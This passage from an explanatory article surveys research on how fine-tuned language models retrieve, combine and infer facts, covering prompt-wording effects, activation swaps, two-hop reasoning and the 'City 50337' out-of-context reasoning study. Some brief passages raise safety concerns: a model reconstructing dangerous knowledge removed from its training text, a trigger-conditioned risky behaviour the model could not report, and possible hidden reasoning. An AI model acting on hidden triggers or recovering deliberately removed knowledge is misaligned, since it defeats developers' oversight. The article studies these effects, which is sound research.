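| "I know that the capital of X is" | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5% | 88.5% |
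| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |

In the training wording, both copies also assigned about the same probability to the right answer. The statement-only copy's accuracy on the list entry stayed at 0.0% in every run, even with four times as much second-stage training.

The 97.7% on the list entry is limited evidence of generalization, because that form is the first-stage key-value line with a hyphen in front. The five-form copy failed on most prompts in the possessive ("X's capital is") and short key-value ("X capital:") forms, which share no two adjacent tokens with any first-stage form. It did worse than the other copy on the relative clause ("The city that is the capital of X is"). The first stage seems to have taught the model to retrieve facts through requests similar to those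 it was trained on, but not through every reasonable wording.

The model's learning in the first stage did not depend on the facts being true. When Jang and colleagues gave every country another country's capital in that stage, accuracy on the list entry for the new capitals still reached 63.9%. When the first stage was about currencies, accuracy reached 90.0%. The model had learned to treat certain requests alike, and this habit, which is closer to a disposition than to a fact, carried over to facts it had not yet seen.

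This also affects which kinds of variety in the training text are useful. After a first stage with statements only, Jang and colleagues wrote only 5% of the new facts in the five request forms. Accuracy on the list entry for other new facts rose to 38.1%, compared with 0.3% when they used paraphrased statements for that 5% instead. Paraphrases that all end in "is" apparently do little to help a model with a request that ends in a colon.

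Accuracy depended heavily on how the request ended. For the statement-only copy, changing the colon in the list entry to "is" raised accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. Jang and colleagues then compared requests by how many of their final tokens matched the training sentence. Average accuracy was 2% with one matching token, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. "For X, the capital is" therefore almost always failed, although its meaning is clear. Meaning still had some influence, since "The seat of government of X is" did much worse than "The capital city of X is", although both end in the same three tokens. Adding thirty tokens of unrelated text before the request did not change which forms worked.

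### Switching retrieval on and off

Because the ending had a strong effect, Jang and colleagues examined the activations at the last token of the request, just before the answer. They call these activations the context state. The model computes this state layer by layer, and the researchers can replace it at any layer with the state from another request, then let the computation continue.

When they replaced the list entry's early-layer state with the one from "The capital of X is", accuracy on the list entry rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Inserting a random state of the same size did not improve accuracy on the list entry, and neither did replacing the activations at the country's name.

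The replacement didn't have to come from the same country. A state from a request about another country gave 95.1%, and one from a request about a currency gave 94.6%. Neither state can contain the right capital, so the later layers must still retrieve it using the country's name in the prompt, and the context state seems to determine whether they do.

Most of the effect came from a single direction, a fixed pattern of changes to the activations. Jang and colleagues calculated it as

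u = average of [h("The value of X is") − h("The value of X:")]

where h is the context state after each prompt and the average runs over country names. Nothing in these prompts concerns capitals. Adding a suitably scaled u to the context state of the list entry nevertheless raised accuracy from 0.0% to 92.1%. A direction taken from an experiment on people's birth years worked nearly as well for capitals (91.0%), and the direction from the capitals worked for birth years (96.9%).

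The result is less clear-cut in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even with only statements in the first stage, this model answered the list entry correctly 60.3% of the time. Replacing the context state brought accuracy close to 100%, and accuracy was still 94.4% when the researchers removed the shared direction from the correction. Qwen's better result without practice and the smaller role of one direction suggest that it had several ways to retrieve a capital.

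### Changing the state only during training

The swaps show how the context state affects retrieval after learning. To find out whether it also matters while a model learns a fact, Jang and colleagues changed it during the second stage. They started from the statement-only copy and kept the training text exactly the same. For a request form f, they calculated

d_f = average h after f − average h after the statement

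using facts from outside the test. While the model trained on "The capital of X is Y.", they added one of these differences to the context state just before Y. For each sentence they chose at random between the list, key-value and question forms, or made no change. After training they stopped interfering and tested the model normally.

The model now answered "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after random changes of the same size. None of the differences came from this request. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 99.3%, although random changes alone raised it to 72.2%. The changes plausibly had some of the same effect as varied wording, because the model had to produce each capital from several context states. The experiment gives strong causal evidence that the state in which a model learns a fact affects which requests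 can retrieve it later.

### Known facts that support new ones

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, study a different kind of transfer, in which a model would use what it already knows to fill in facts it was never taught. They took a familiar relation, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with a random word, so that Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned models on statements that, in a certain novel, the emblem of Paris is the crab, without mentioning continents, and tested whether the models would also name the crab as the emblem of Munich.

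The tests covered 70 relations and eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned the training examples perfectly, but success on the remaining places or people varied widely between relations. Success depended on how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's activations at the place's name before fine-tuning. Across relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with later success at 0.87 to 0.92. The model's ability to state the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 once Mehri and Schütze controlled for the probe's accuracy.

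This fits the biography experiments, in which models also answered questions best when a probe could read the detail from the name. In both cases, a model that could recite a fact could not necessarily use it elsewhere. But the result doesn't explain why the list entry fails, because Mehri and Schütze tested new subjects, which they explicitly distinguish from rewording the same fact. Each of their new facts also appeared in four wordings, and the capitals in the experiment by Jang and colleagues were arbitrary, so no shared pattern could have helped the model. The evidence is also correlational, since Mehri and Schütze measured how readable each relation was but did not change it.

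### The fact or the way to it

The swaps are the best evidence that a fact's wording affects only how the model retrieves it. They left the model's weights unchanged and contained no information about capitals, yet they made hundreds of capitals retrievable.

The single biographies are harder to explain in this way. Fine-tuning rarely helped with them, and probing showed that the model had not attached most details to the name, so the wording and order had affected storage itself. The training-time experiment by Jang and colleagues also makes it hard to separate storage strictly from retrieval, because it changed later retrieval by changing the conditions under which the model stored the fact.

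Small models may store a fact twice. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained a model with 35 million parameters on the biographies of 15,000 invented people. It could complete 83.8% of the biographical details. When they added questions and answers about the same people to the training set, this fell to 18.8%, while accuracy on the questions was nearly 100%. If both formats had used one stored copy of each fact, adding the questions should have lowered the first score only slightly. Howe and Wingate conclude that the formats competed for space in the model. They chose enough people to strain the model's capacity, so a larger model might not show this loss, though it could still keep separate copies.

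The format of the training text also matters in larger models. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training cutoff. The model then answered only 11% of exam-style questions about them. Across about 4,000 fine-tuning runs on Gemini 1.5 models, question-and-answer pairs taught facts far better than articles did. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) proposes training a model on questions and answers before the documents, so that it first learns how people will ask for the information. This order, also used in the capitals experiment, worked better than the usual practice of putting the questions last.

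The largest models store many more facts than they can retrieve, but wording seems to explain little of the gap. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article text that precedes it, and as retrievable if the model could reliably answer four questions about it without that text, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly retrieve about a quarter to a third. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they had missed.

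Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counted as stored after one success but as retrieved only after four. But Gemini 3 Pro also retrieved fewer of the stored facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages (63.3%) than from the most visited (84.6%), and nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions. By contrast, in 104 statistical comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that followed Wikipedia's wording closely and more natural ones.

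This makes it unlikely that today's largest models depend on exact phrasing for most of the facts they have learned. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because both kinds of wording were ordinary questions, which these models have been trained on extensively, and many of the facts probably appeared in several pre-training documents. Fine-tuning a model on a single description of a new product provides much less variety.

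## A new citizenship: facts that can be stated but not combined

Iwakura Tomomi was a nineteenth-century Japanese statesman. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on the false statement that he is a citizen of New Zealand, until the model can repeat it. They then ask who heads the government of the country where Iwakura Tomomi holds citizenship. The answer depends on the new fact about his citizenship and on an older fact about who governs New Zealand. New Zealand is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but does not appear in the question. Researchers call each step a hop.

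The expected answer is Jacinda Ardern, who was New Zealand's prime minister until 2023. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) put the question to a fine-tuned model, which wrote that he was "also a citizen of New Zealand". The model could state the new fact but did not use it to name the prime minister.

If a model first writes "He is a citizen of New Zealand", it splits the problem into two ordinary questions, so most of the tests below require an immediate answer.

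### Two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) named this failure the "two-hop curse" in the first version of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned four models from 2024, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all of these facts, wording each one 30 ways and keeping the two facts of a pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training set also contained the two-step question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both directly and with the steps written out, so the models had practice at combining facts. The test used the other 243 pairs.

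All four models recalled the single facts, and they usually answered the two-step questions correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two open models gave the right city no higher probability than a city picked at random from the other answers.

One possible explanation is that the facts are in the wrong order inside the network. A transformer computes its next token in a single pass through its layers. If the fact about Russ's spouse is in layer 20 and the fact about Hay's birthplace is in layer 10, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the city. But about half of all pairs should be in the right order by luck, so accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 by training the spouse facts only in lower layers and the birthplaces only in higher ones, and direct answers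 stayed at chance. They also stayed at chance when an extra training signal rewarded the model for representing Hay in layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

Their own hypothesis is that the model holds the bridge, Hay, in two forms that don't match. "Russ's spouse is Hay" trains the model to produce Hay as an output, while "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to use Hay as an input. Wang and Sun attributed part of the reversal curse to the same mismatch.

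The toy model of the reversal curse shows why this would matter. Ignore the difference between relations, and let the model apply its matrix W twice, once per step. Training on the two facts adds c u_Hay v_Russᵀ and c u_Showing v_Hayᵀ to W. Applying W to v_Russ then gives roughly c u_Hay, which is Hay as an output. Applying W to that result gives

c² (v_Hay · u_Hay) u_Showing + c² (v_D · u_Hay) u_E + …

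where D is any other person in the training set and E is D's birthplace. If Hay's two vectors are no more alike than any other pair, with a cosine of 0.1, both terms have the same size, and Showing is no more likely than any other city. Writing out the step removes the problem. Once the word "Hay" is in the text, the model starts again from v_Hay, and the term for Showing is ten times as large as the term for any other city.

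### Facts that share a document

Accuracy rose above chance when Balesni and colleagues always put a chain's two facts in the same training document. This may not show that the model combined the facts, because Showing now came after Russ in the same text and the model could learn to associate them directly. When facts from ten other chains separated the two, accuracy fell back to chance, although the right city remained slightly more probable than a random one. Llama 3 8B also scored above chance without any fine-tuning when its prompt contained both facts among facts from ten other chains.

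Developers can apply a version of this when they arrange training text. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia articles, either one at a time or with several related articles joined in one training sequence. Joining four articles raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 57% to 67% on questions that need more than one article. The gain disappeared when the model could not attend from one article to another. Before answering, these models wrote out the articles they recalled, and part of the gain came from recalling the right ones, so the result provides little evidence about answers given without that step.

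### One new fact and one old one

Balesni and colleagues also tested chains in which only one fact was new. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite language. The model could answer by combining the new fact with what it already knew about Scala. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly; when asked directly, it knew only about 65% of the older facts. The researchers regard this as definitive evidence that models can combine facts without writing out the steps.

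Some of the 20% probably comes from guessing. When Shi repeated the test, Llama 3 8B scored 8% before it had learned anything about the invented people and 17% afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B barely improved, from 9% to 11%.

Shi's main experiments test the same kind of chain, but give real people and things a false new property, one at a time. The questions come from MQuAKE, a public benchmark for knowledge editing (changing single facts in a trained model). Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time and 86–91% of the older facts needed for the second step. Yet each answered only 30% of 213 two-step questions correctly, down from 51–54% on the same chains with the original, true facts.

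In between 25% and 56% of the errors, the model gave the bridge instead of the answer. For example, after training on the claim that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, a model asked for the official language of her country answered "Latvia". In other errors, the model relied on the old fact. After training on the claim that gelato originated in Portugal, it answered "Rome" when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated.

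Ordinary fine-tuning does much better when the new fact comes last in the chain, with accuracy between 81% and 89%. For example, a model trained on an author's new citizenship is asked for the citizenship of the person who wrote a certain book. But the answer to such a question is the word that training made more probable. After the same training, the models got wrong 58–74% of the questions they had previously answered correctly about the same relation for other subjects, so they may just have been producing the new word too readily.

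### Where the second step uses the country

Shi looked for the layers in which the second step uses the bridge. The question describes the country with a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Iwakura Tomomi". At the last token of this phrase, Shi replaced the model's activations in one layer with those the original model produces at the country's name in "This is about New Zealand". If later layers can use the inserted country, accuracy should rise.

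In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the insertion worked best between layers 2 and 10. Accuracy on a separate set of chains rose from 6% to 20%, compared with 34% when the question named the country. Insertion in late layers hardly helped, because the second step had already begun without the country. To find where the model stops reading the description, Shi blocked all later tokens from attending to it from a given layer upwards. Blocking from layer 24 on preserved 99% of the right answers, while blocking from the early layers on removed 40–48% of them. Shi calls the layers between these two points the reading window.

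More than half of the right answers stayed correct even when the description could not influence the rest of the text. The original models probably reached some of these answers without combining facts, for example through a memorised association between a person and a head of state. If so, the 51–54% overstates how often they combine facts.

Shi then applied the replacement to the fine-tuned models. On a version of the 213 questions phrased as sentences to complete, inserting the new country within the window raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55%. The original model had scored slightly lower (51%) on its own facts in this form. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Like the swaps of the context state in the capitals experiment, the replacement changed no weights. But it supplied the result of the first step,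 so it shows that the second step still works without explaining why the first step fails to supply that result itself.

Before training, the description's activations in layer 24 were closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of the questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figure was only 38%, although the models could nearly always name the new country when asked. Shi concludes that fine-tuning had stored the country near the output, as a word to say, and left the middle layers mostly unchanged.

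### A loss term for the bridge

If this is right, training should change the description's activations directly. Shi added two terms to the usual next-token loss. The first is

L_read = ‖h_t(d) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

Here d is a description such as "the country of citizenship of Iwakura Tomomi", and h_t(d) is the activation vector that the model being trained has at the end of d in layer t. The vector e_t(o) comes from the original model, in the same layer, as it reads "New Zealand" in a neutral sentence. The term is zero when the two are identical. Shi set t to the layer where the reading window ends, since training a layer also changes the ones below it. The second term, L_keep, penalises changes to the same description for three other people, so that they don't become New Zealanders too. The whole loss is

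L = L_LM + 3 (L_read + L_keep)

where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss on the new fact and six paraphrases. None of the training text contains a two-step question. In the toy model, L_read would move the result of the first step from u towards v, the form that the second step needs.

The table shows accuracy on two-step questions in which the new fact comes first. CaKE is an editing method that adds practice questions written by another language model.

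| Model | Original facts, no training | Ordinary fine-tuning | CaKE | Shi's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 27% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 34% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 31% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 38% | 42% | 78% |

These scores are lenient, since a question counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the answer to either of its two phrasings. Under a stricter rule that also rejects answers naming the bridge, the three smaller models scored 45–53% with the new loss, still above the 30–37% for their original facts. About a quarter of the test questions repeated the trained descriptions word for word, but accuracy on the rest was almost the same, so the gain doesn't depend on this repetition. On the invented people of Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question names the bridge.

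The most informative control changed only the target. When Shi pulled the description towards the vector that makes the model say "New Zealand", rather than towards the one it has when reading the name, accuracy was only 22–23%, below ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a training signal about the right country is therefore not enough, and the form of the signal matters.

Even with L_keep, the method made the three smaller models lose 34–54% of their correct answers about the same relation for other subjects, though they lost more under ordinary fine-tuning. The method also requires a bridge that the original model had already learned, so there is no earlier reading to copy for Hay, who exists only in the fine-tuning data.

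### Faulty writing or missing reasoning

Shi argues that a fine-tuned model's ability to reason is intact, but that fine-tuning stores the new fact in the wrong form. Much earlier work assumed instead that the model has the fact but has not learned to reason with it, in which case the natural remedy would be to train it on examples of such reasoning.

For a new fact about a familiar country, the evidence favours Shi. Practice questions barely helped. CaKE's results were close to those of ordinary fine-tuning, and questions the model wrote for itself raised accuracy to only 34–38%. The 450 worked chains in the earlier experiment had not helped with new chains either. Supplying the right activations restored the second step without any practice.

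This account is incomplete when the second fact is also new. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts. It learned every fact separately, but the two-step questions in its training used only some of them. After long training, it could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already been used as the second step in other training questions. It always failed if that fact had appeared in training only by itself.

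By layer 5, the network had formed a usable representation of the bridge, so the problem was in the layers above. When the network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, a conversion that Zhang and colleagues found to be almost purely linear. A two-step question requires the upper layers to look up a second fact, which they have never had to do for facts learned alone. The remedy again involved the form of the facts. Further training the upper layers on single facts, given as internal representations instead of words, substantially improved the failing cases without any additional two-step questions.

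Running the network's layers twice with the same weights also helped, because a fact learned once is then available to both steps. But in Zhang and Chen's *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), standard and plain looped networks answered at most 1.2% of questions whose bridge had never been a bridge in training, perhaps because training included few two-step examples per fact. Two modified networks, which pass the bridge to the second round as if it were an ordinary input word, answered nearly all of these questions when training scored only the final answer.

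Language models, however, learn to predict every token. When trained this way, one of the two modified networks never succeeded. The other reached between 50% and 98%, depending on the random start, and then declined, although it could still recall both facts. So even a network built to pass the bridge on in the right form can lose the ability to combine facts as ordinary training continues.

These results suggest that a fully invented chain can fail at two points. The first fact may not yield its bridge in a usable form, and the second may be unavailable in the layers where it is needed. Pre-training has presumably made facts about New Zealand available in those layers, which would explain why repairing the first step is enough in Shi's experiments but why both steps would need repair for Russ and Hay. This remains a conjecture because none of these studies repaired both steps in the same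 pre-trained model.

### Models without fine-tuning

The models in these tests also failed on about half of the chains made of facts they had learned in pre-training, so fine-tuning can't be the whole problem. Shi used the new loss to retrain Qwen2.5-7B on true facts it had already learned, then tested it on two-step questions whose second steps were not part of that training. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%, so it made known facts harder to combine with others.

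Large-scale pre-training alone doesn't guarantee that a model can combine facts, even when they are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, pre-trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, nearly all of them on a trillion tokens. The test prompt gave three people's birth years. It then introduced three more people, stating only whose birth year each of them shared, and asked when one of these three was born. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. When the prompt stated the birth year directly and had no unrelated text, every model was right at least 99% of the time.

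The amount of training may explain much of this. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch. The models learned to combine facts without writing out the steps, but the data required grew exponentially with the number of steps.

The largest models have quickly improved at combining facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models with questions about real facts, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. The two newer models did best when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information but give the model more tokens to compute over. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, and there is a small chance that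 it sometimes used hidden reasoning. Later in 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* put that model's limit at roughly four to five steps, compared with two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither of these tests involved fine-tuned facts, so they don't show whether a newly taught citizenship would now combine as well as an old one. In Shi's comparison of two sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger model did better with both kinds of fact, but facts taught by ordinary fine-tuning still scored 23 points below the model's original knowledge at 14 billion parameters, compared with 24 points below at 7 billion.

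## City 50337: a fact inferred from scattered distances

Fine-tuned models can sometimes work out a fact that appears in none of their training texts, even though they often fail to combine two facts that appear there explicitly. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on statements that each gave the distance or compass direction between a place with a code name, such as "City 50337", and another city. City 50337 was Paris, but no document included this fact. When asked which real cities the codes stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average.

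Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model infers something from evidence scattered across many training documents. They became interested in it because of AI safety. Developers may try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by deleting it from the training text, but a model might reconstruct that knowledge from clues in the remaining documents.

### A hidden value behind the documents

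Every task in the study starts from a latent z, a value that no document states. One procedure, φ_T, generates the training documents from z, and another, φ_E, generates the test questions:

d₁, d₂, …, d_n ~ φ_T(z)

Q ~ φ_E(z)

For City 50337, z is Paris. The training documents give distances, for example that City 50337 is 11,800 km from Santiago. The test questions, such as "What country is City 50337 located in?", look so different from these documents that memorising distances does not help answer them.

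A model could answer correctly by luck, because Paris is famous and the model might name it for any unknown city. For most tests, Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often a model gave the same answer when asked about a different code name, and used that rate as the baseline. For multiple-choice questions about cities, the baseline was the original model's score.

### Five tasks

| Task | Hidden value | What one training document shows | Example of a test |
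|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 11,800 km from Santiago | Choose a food that is common in City 50337 |
| Coins | A coin lands heads 80% of the time | The coin landed heads once | Bet on the coin |
| Functions | A function divides by 3 and rounds down | The function turns 19 into 6 | Write the function's definition |
| Mixture of Functions | The outputs come from x − 1 or 3x | Three inputs with their outputs | Choose the two functions from a list |
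| Parity Learning | One variable is 1, another is 0 | The sum of several variables is odd | Give the value of one variable |

The Locations task used codes for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Treutlein and colleagues compared each place with 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. They asked for both the distance and the direction, in five phrasings each, which makes 5,000 examples per place. Another 45 examples per place compared it with the other coded places. The full set had 25,225 examples, about half of them distances, and training used each one once. The system prompt also included the considerable hint that a GPS company had assigned codes to real cities.

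Ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 predicted distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. They also gave the right food a probability of 57% when the four other options came from neighbouring countries. The food question takes two steps, from the code to France and from France to a dish, like the questions about Iwakura Tomomi's new citizenship. The models' distance predictions were less accurate for cities less than 2,000 km from the hidden city. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble writing distances unlike those in training, so a model could identify a city and still misjudge how far it is from its neighbours.

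In the Coins task, each document gave the result of a single flip, in the form of a short Python program and its output. Two of the four coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The bias was 70% for half of the models and 80% for the rest. Distinguishing these two biases with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, so the model had to combine many documents. When asked to choose, every model preferred 80%, but those trained on 80% preferred it more strongly. Treutlein and colleagues could tell from the strength of this preference alone which bias a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models also exaggerated the bias, putting the probability of heads above 90% after training on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 could identify which way a biased coin leaned but could not tell biased coins from fair ones, whereas GPT-4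 could do both.

The Functions task had 19 simple functions, each with a name of six random letters, and 96,000 examples. About half of the examples gave a function's output for a whole number between −99 and 98. The others combined several outputs or added numbers to them, but used only eight of the functions. GPT-3.5 could write correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions, and in a separate run with larger constants it could define x + 883. But its results were erratic. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of success with x + 5, often writing x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It was also weak at combining the eleven functions that it had not combined in training. It beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the output of another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract two outputs.

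Parity Learning used eight variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each document showed whether the sum of four to six of them was even or odd. If A + B + C + D is odd and A + B + C + D + E is even, then E must be 1, which neither sum shows alone. After training on 32,000 examples, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the values in new programs, for example to divide a variable by three. Two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, also beat the baseline after training on twelve times as many examples.

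In all these tasks, a name such as "City 50337" gives the model something to attach the hidden value to. The Mixture of Functions task has no such name. Each document showed three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, without naming either or mentioning that there were two. The models then had to pick exactly the right pair from a list of five functions. They did so more often than the baseline but still performed poorly. They also gave the correct number of functions more often than the baseline.

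GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring the hidden values in all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. In three of the four, it was no better at the training task, so more accurate learning of the training examples can't explain the difference in those three.

### Three distances and one city

A few distances are enough to narrow down a place. Suppose that the training set puts City 50337 5,500 km from Montreal, 6,000 km from Kinshasa and 8,200 km from Beijing. The table shows the real distances for four candidates, to the nearest hundred kilometres:

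| Candidate | Montreal | Kinshasa | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5,500 | 6,000 | 8,200 |
| Brussels | 5,500 | 6,200 | 8,000 |
| Amsterdam | 5,500 | 6,400 | 7,800 |
| Madrid | 5,500 | 5,300 | 9,200 |

The distance from Montreal shows only that City 50337 is somewhere on a large circle, which passes close to all four cities. The distance from Kinshasa gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, one near Paris and one in the Atlantic north of Brazil. The distance from Beijing rules out the Atlantic point.

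Treutlein and colleagues made this harder by adding a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounding the result, so that the model could not match the numbers with distances memorised in pre-training. Errors of this size still rule out Amsterdam and Madrid, but not Brussels. More distances would identify the city because random errors largely cancel out. A single error is typically about 115 km, while the average of 500 independent errors is typically about 5 km.

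Fine-tuning involves no explicit geometry, but many small adjustments can have a similar effect. As a simplified model, suppose that the code name gives every known city c a score s_c. The scores determine π_c, the probability that the code means c, in the same way that logits determine the probability of a word. Suppose also that the model already knows its geography, so that P(y | c) is the probability it gives to a distance y if the place is c. Its prediction for the code is then the weighted average P(y) = Σ π_c P(y | c). A training step of size η on the distance y changes each score by

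Δs_c = η π_c (P(y | c) / P(y) − 1)

A city's score rises if the stated distance is more likely for that city than for the average candidate, and falls if it is less likely. Suppose the four candidates start at 25% each, and P(y | c) is the same for every city that fits the distance and zero for the rest. The distance from Montreal changes no scores, because all four cities fit it. The distance from Kinshasa raises the scores of Paris and Brussels by 0.25η and lowers the other two by the same amount. Over hundreds of distances, Paris's gains add up, while Brussels gains from some distances and loses from others.

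Because of the factor π_c, a city with a low starting probability gains probability slowly, even if it fits the evidence. This may explain why GPT-3.5 identified the hidden city as Istanbul when it was Ankara, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the training data. Yet the model could tell Paris from London, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul. Treutlein and colleagues attribute the error to a pre-training bias towards well-known cities, so they used only large, famous ones in the main experiment.

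A reader gave a similar explanation in a comment on Treutlein and colleagues' post about their study. On this view, a model can already represent a function such as x − 176 and answer questions about it after pre-training. Fine-tuning adds only the connection between the name f and this existing concept. Each training step slightly strengthens that connection, until the name alone activates the concept.

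How well a model predicted a function's outputs was only weakly correlated with how well it defined the function. The correlation was about 0.16 across models and functions when Treutlein tested predictions on numbers outside the training range. For the function 1.75x, one model predicted correctly 82% of the time on such numbers, yet its definitions included 2x, 3.5x and 15.23x. A model may therefore learn to calculate a function without fully connecting the function's name to the concept it would use to describe it.

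### One vector for a concept

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such a connection inside Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025. They trained it on the Locations and Functions tasks, and on choices between a risky and a safe option. For the risk task, they tested whether the model could say that it was risk-seeking or cautious. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups such self-descriptions with inferring hidden values, since both require a model to find a pattern across many training examples.

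The researchers used LoRA, a widely used and economical method of fine-tuning. It leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A. For an input x, the layer then computes

Wx + BAx

The second term is what fine-tuning contributes, and it could differ greatly from token to token. Wang and colleagues trained LoRA on a single layer and recorded this term at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For almost every pair of tokens, the two vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so they lay along nearly the same line. Training had used little more than one of the 64 independent directions that the matrices allowed.

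This suggested that fine-tuning had in effect produced a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes a model's output when added to its internal activations. To test this, Wang and colleagues extracted the vector from 20 recorded vectors in two ways. They either calculated the first principal component, which is the direction along which the vectors vary most, or scaled the vectors to the same length and averaged them. They then scaled the result to match the LoRA term's average strength along that direction and used it in place of LoRA. For the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched LoRA in some early layers but were less consistent and generalized less well overall.

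Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, starting from random vectors and leaving the model's weights unchanged. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name. These vectors did as well as LoRA or better on all three tasks. This result is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because a single vector of a few thousand numbers can add little information about distances, countries and foods. The model must already have contained most of the information it used.

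They hypothesize that the original model already represents the hidden concept and uses it for many purposes, and that fine-tuning learns a vector that activates this representation. The model would then improve at the training task and at everything else that depends on the concept.

Some results fit this less well. The learned vectors for functions had very low cosines with an obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for the real concept and those for the code name. Training runs with different random starts also produced quite different vectors for the same function. Several vectors can apparently have the same effect, so it is unclear whether each one points at the concept in any simple sense. Wang and colleagues also checked which words each extracted vector made most likely. For the vector that made the model safer, these included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in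 several languages, but for Tokyo they included "URI" and "engender", which have no obvious connection to the city.

The study is also only a partial replication on a newer model. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to all layers, Gemma learned the training tasks but had almost no success on the test questions about cities and functions. They suspect that training one layer works better because it keeps the model from fitting the training set too closely. Even with one layer trained, the results they show for Tokyo were clearly above zero only in layers 14 to 16.

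The explanation also does not cover knowledge of a conditional behaviour. In another task, Gemma learned to choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A single steering vector was enough to produce this behaviour on new examples. But neither LoRA nor the vector enabled the model to report that it had such a trigger, so there was no successful inference to explain.

### From Paris back to the code

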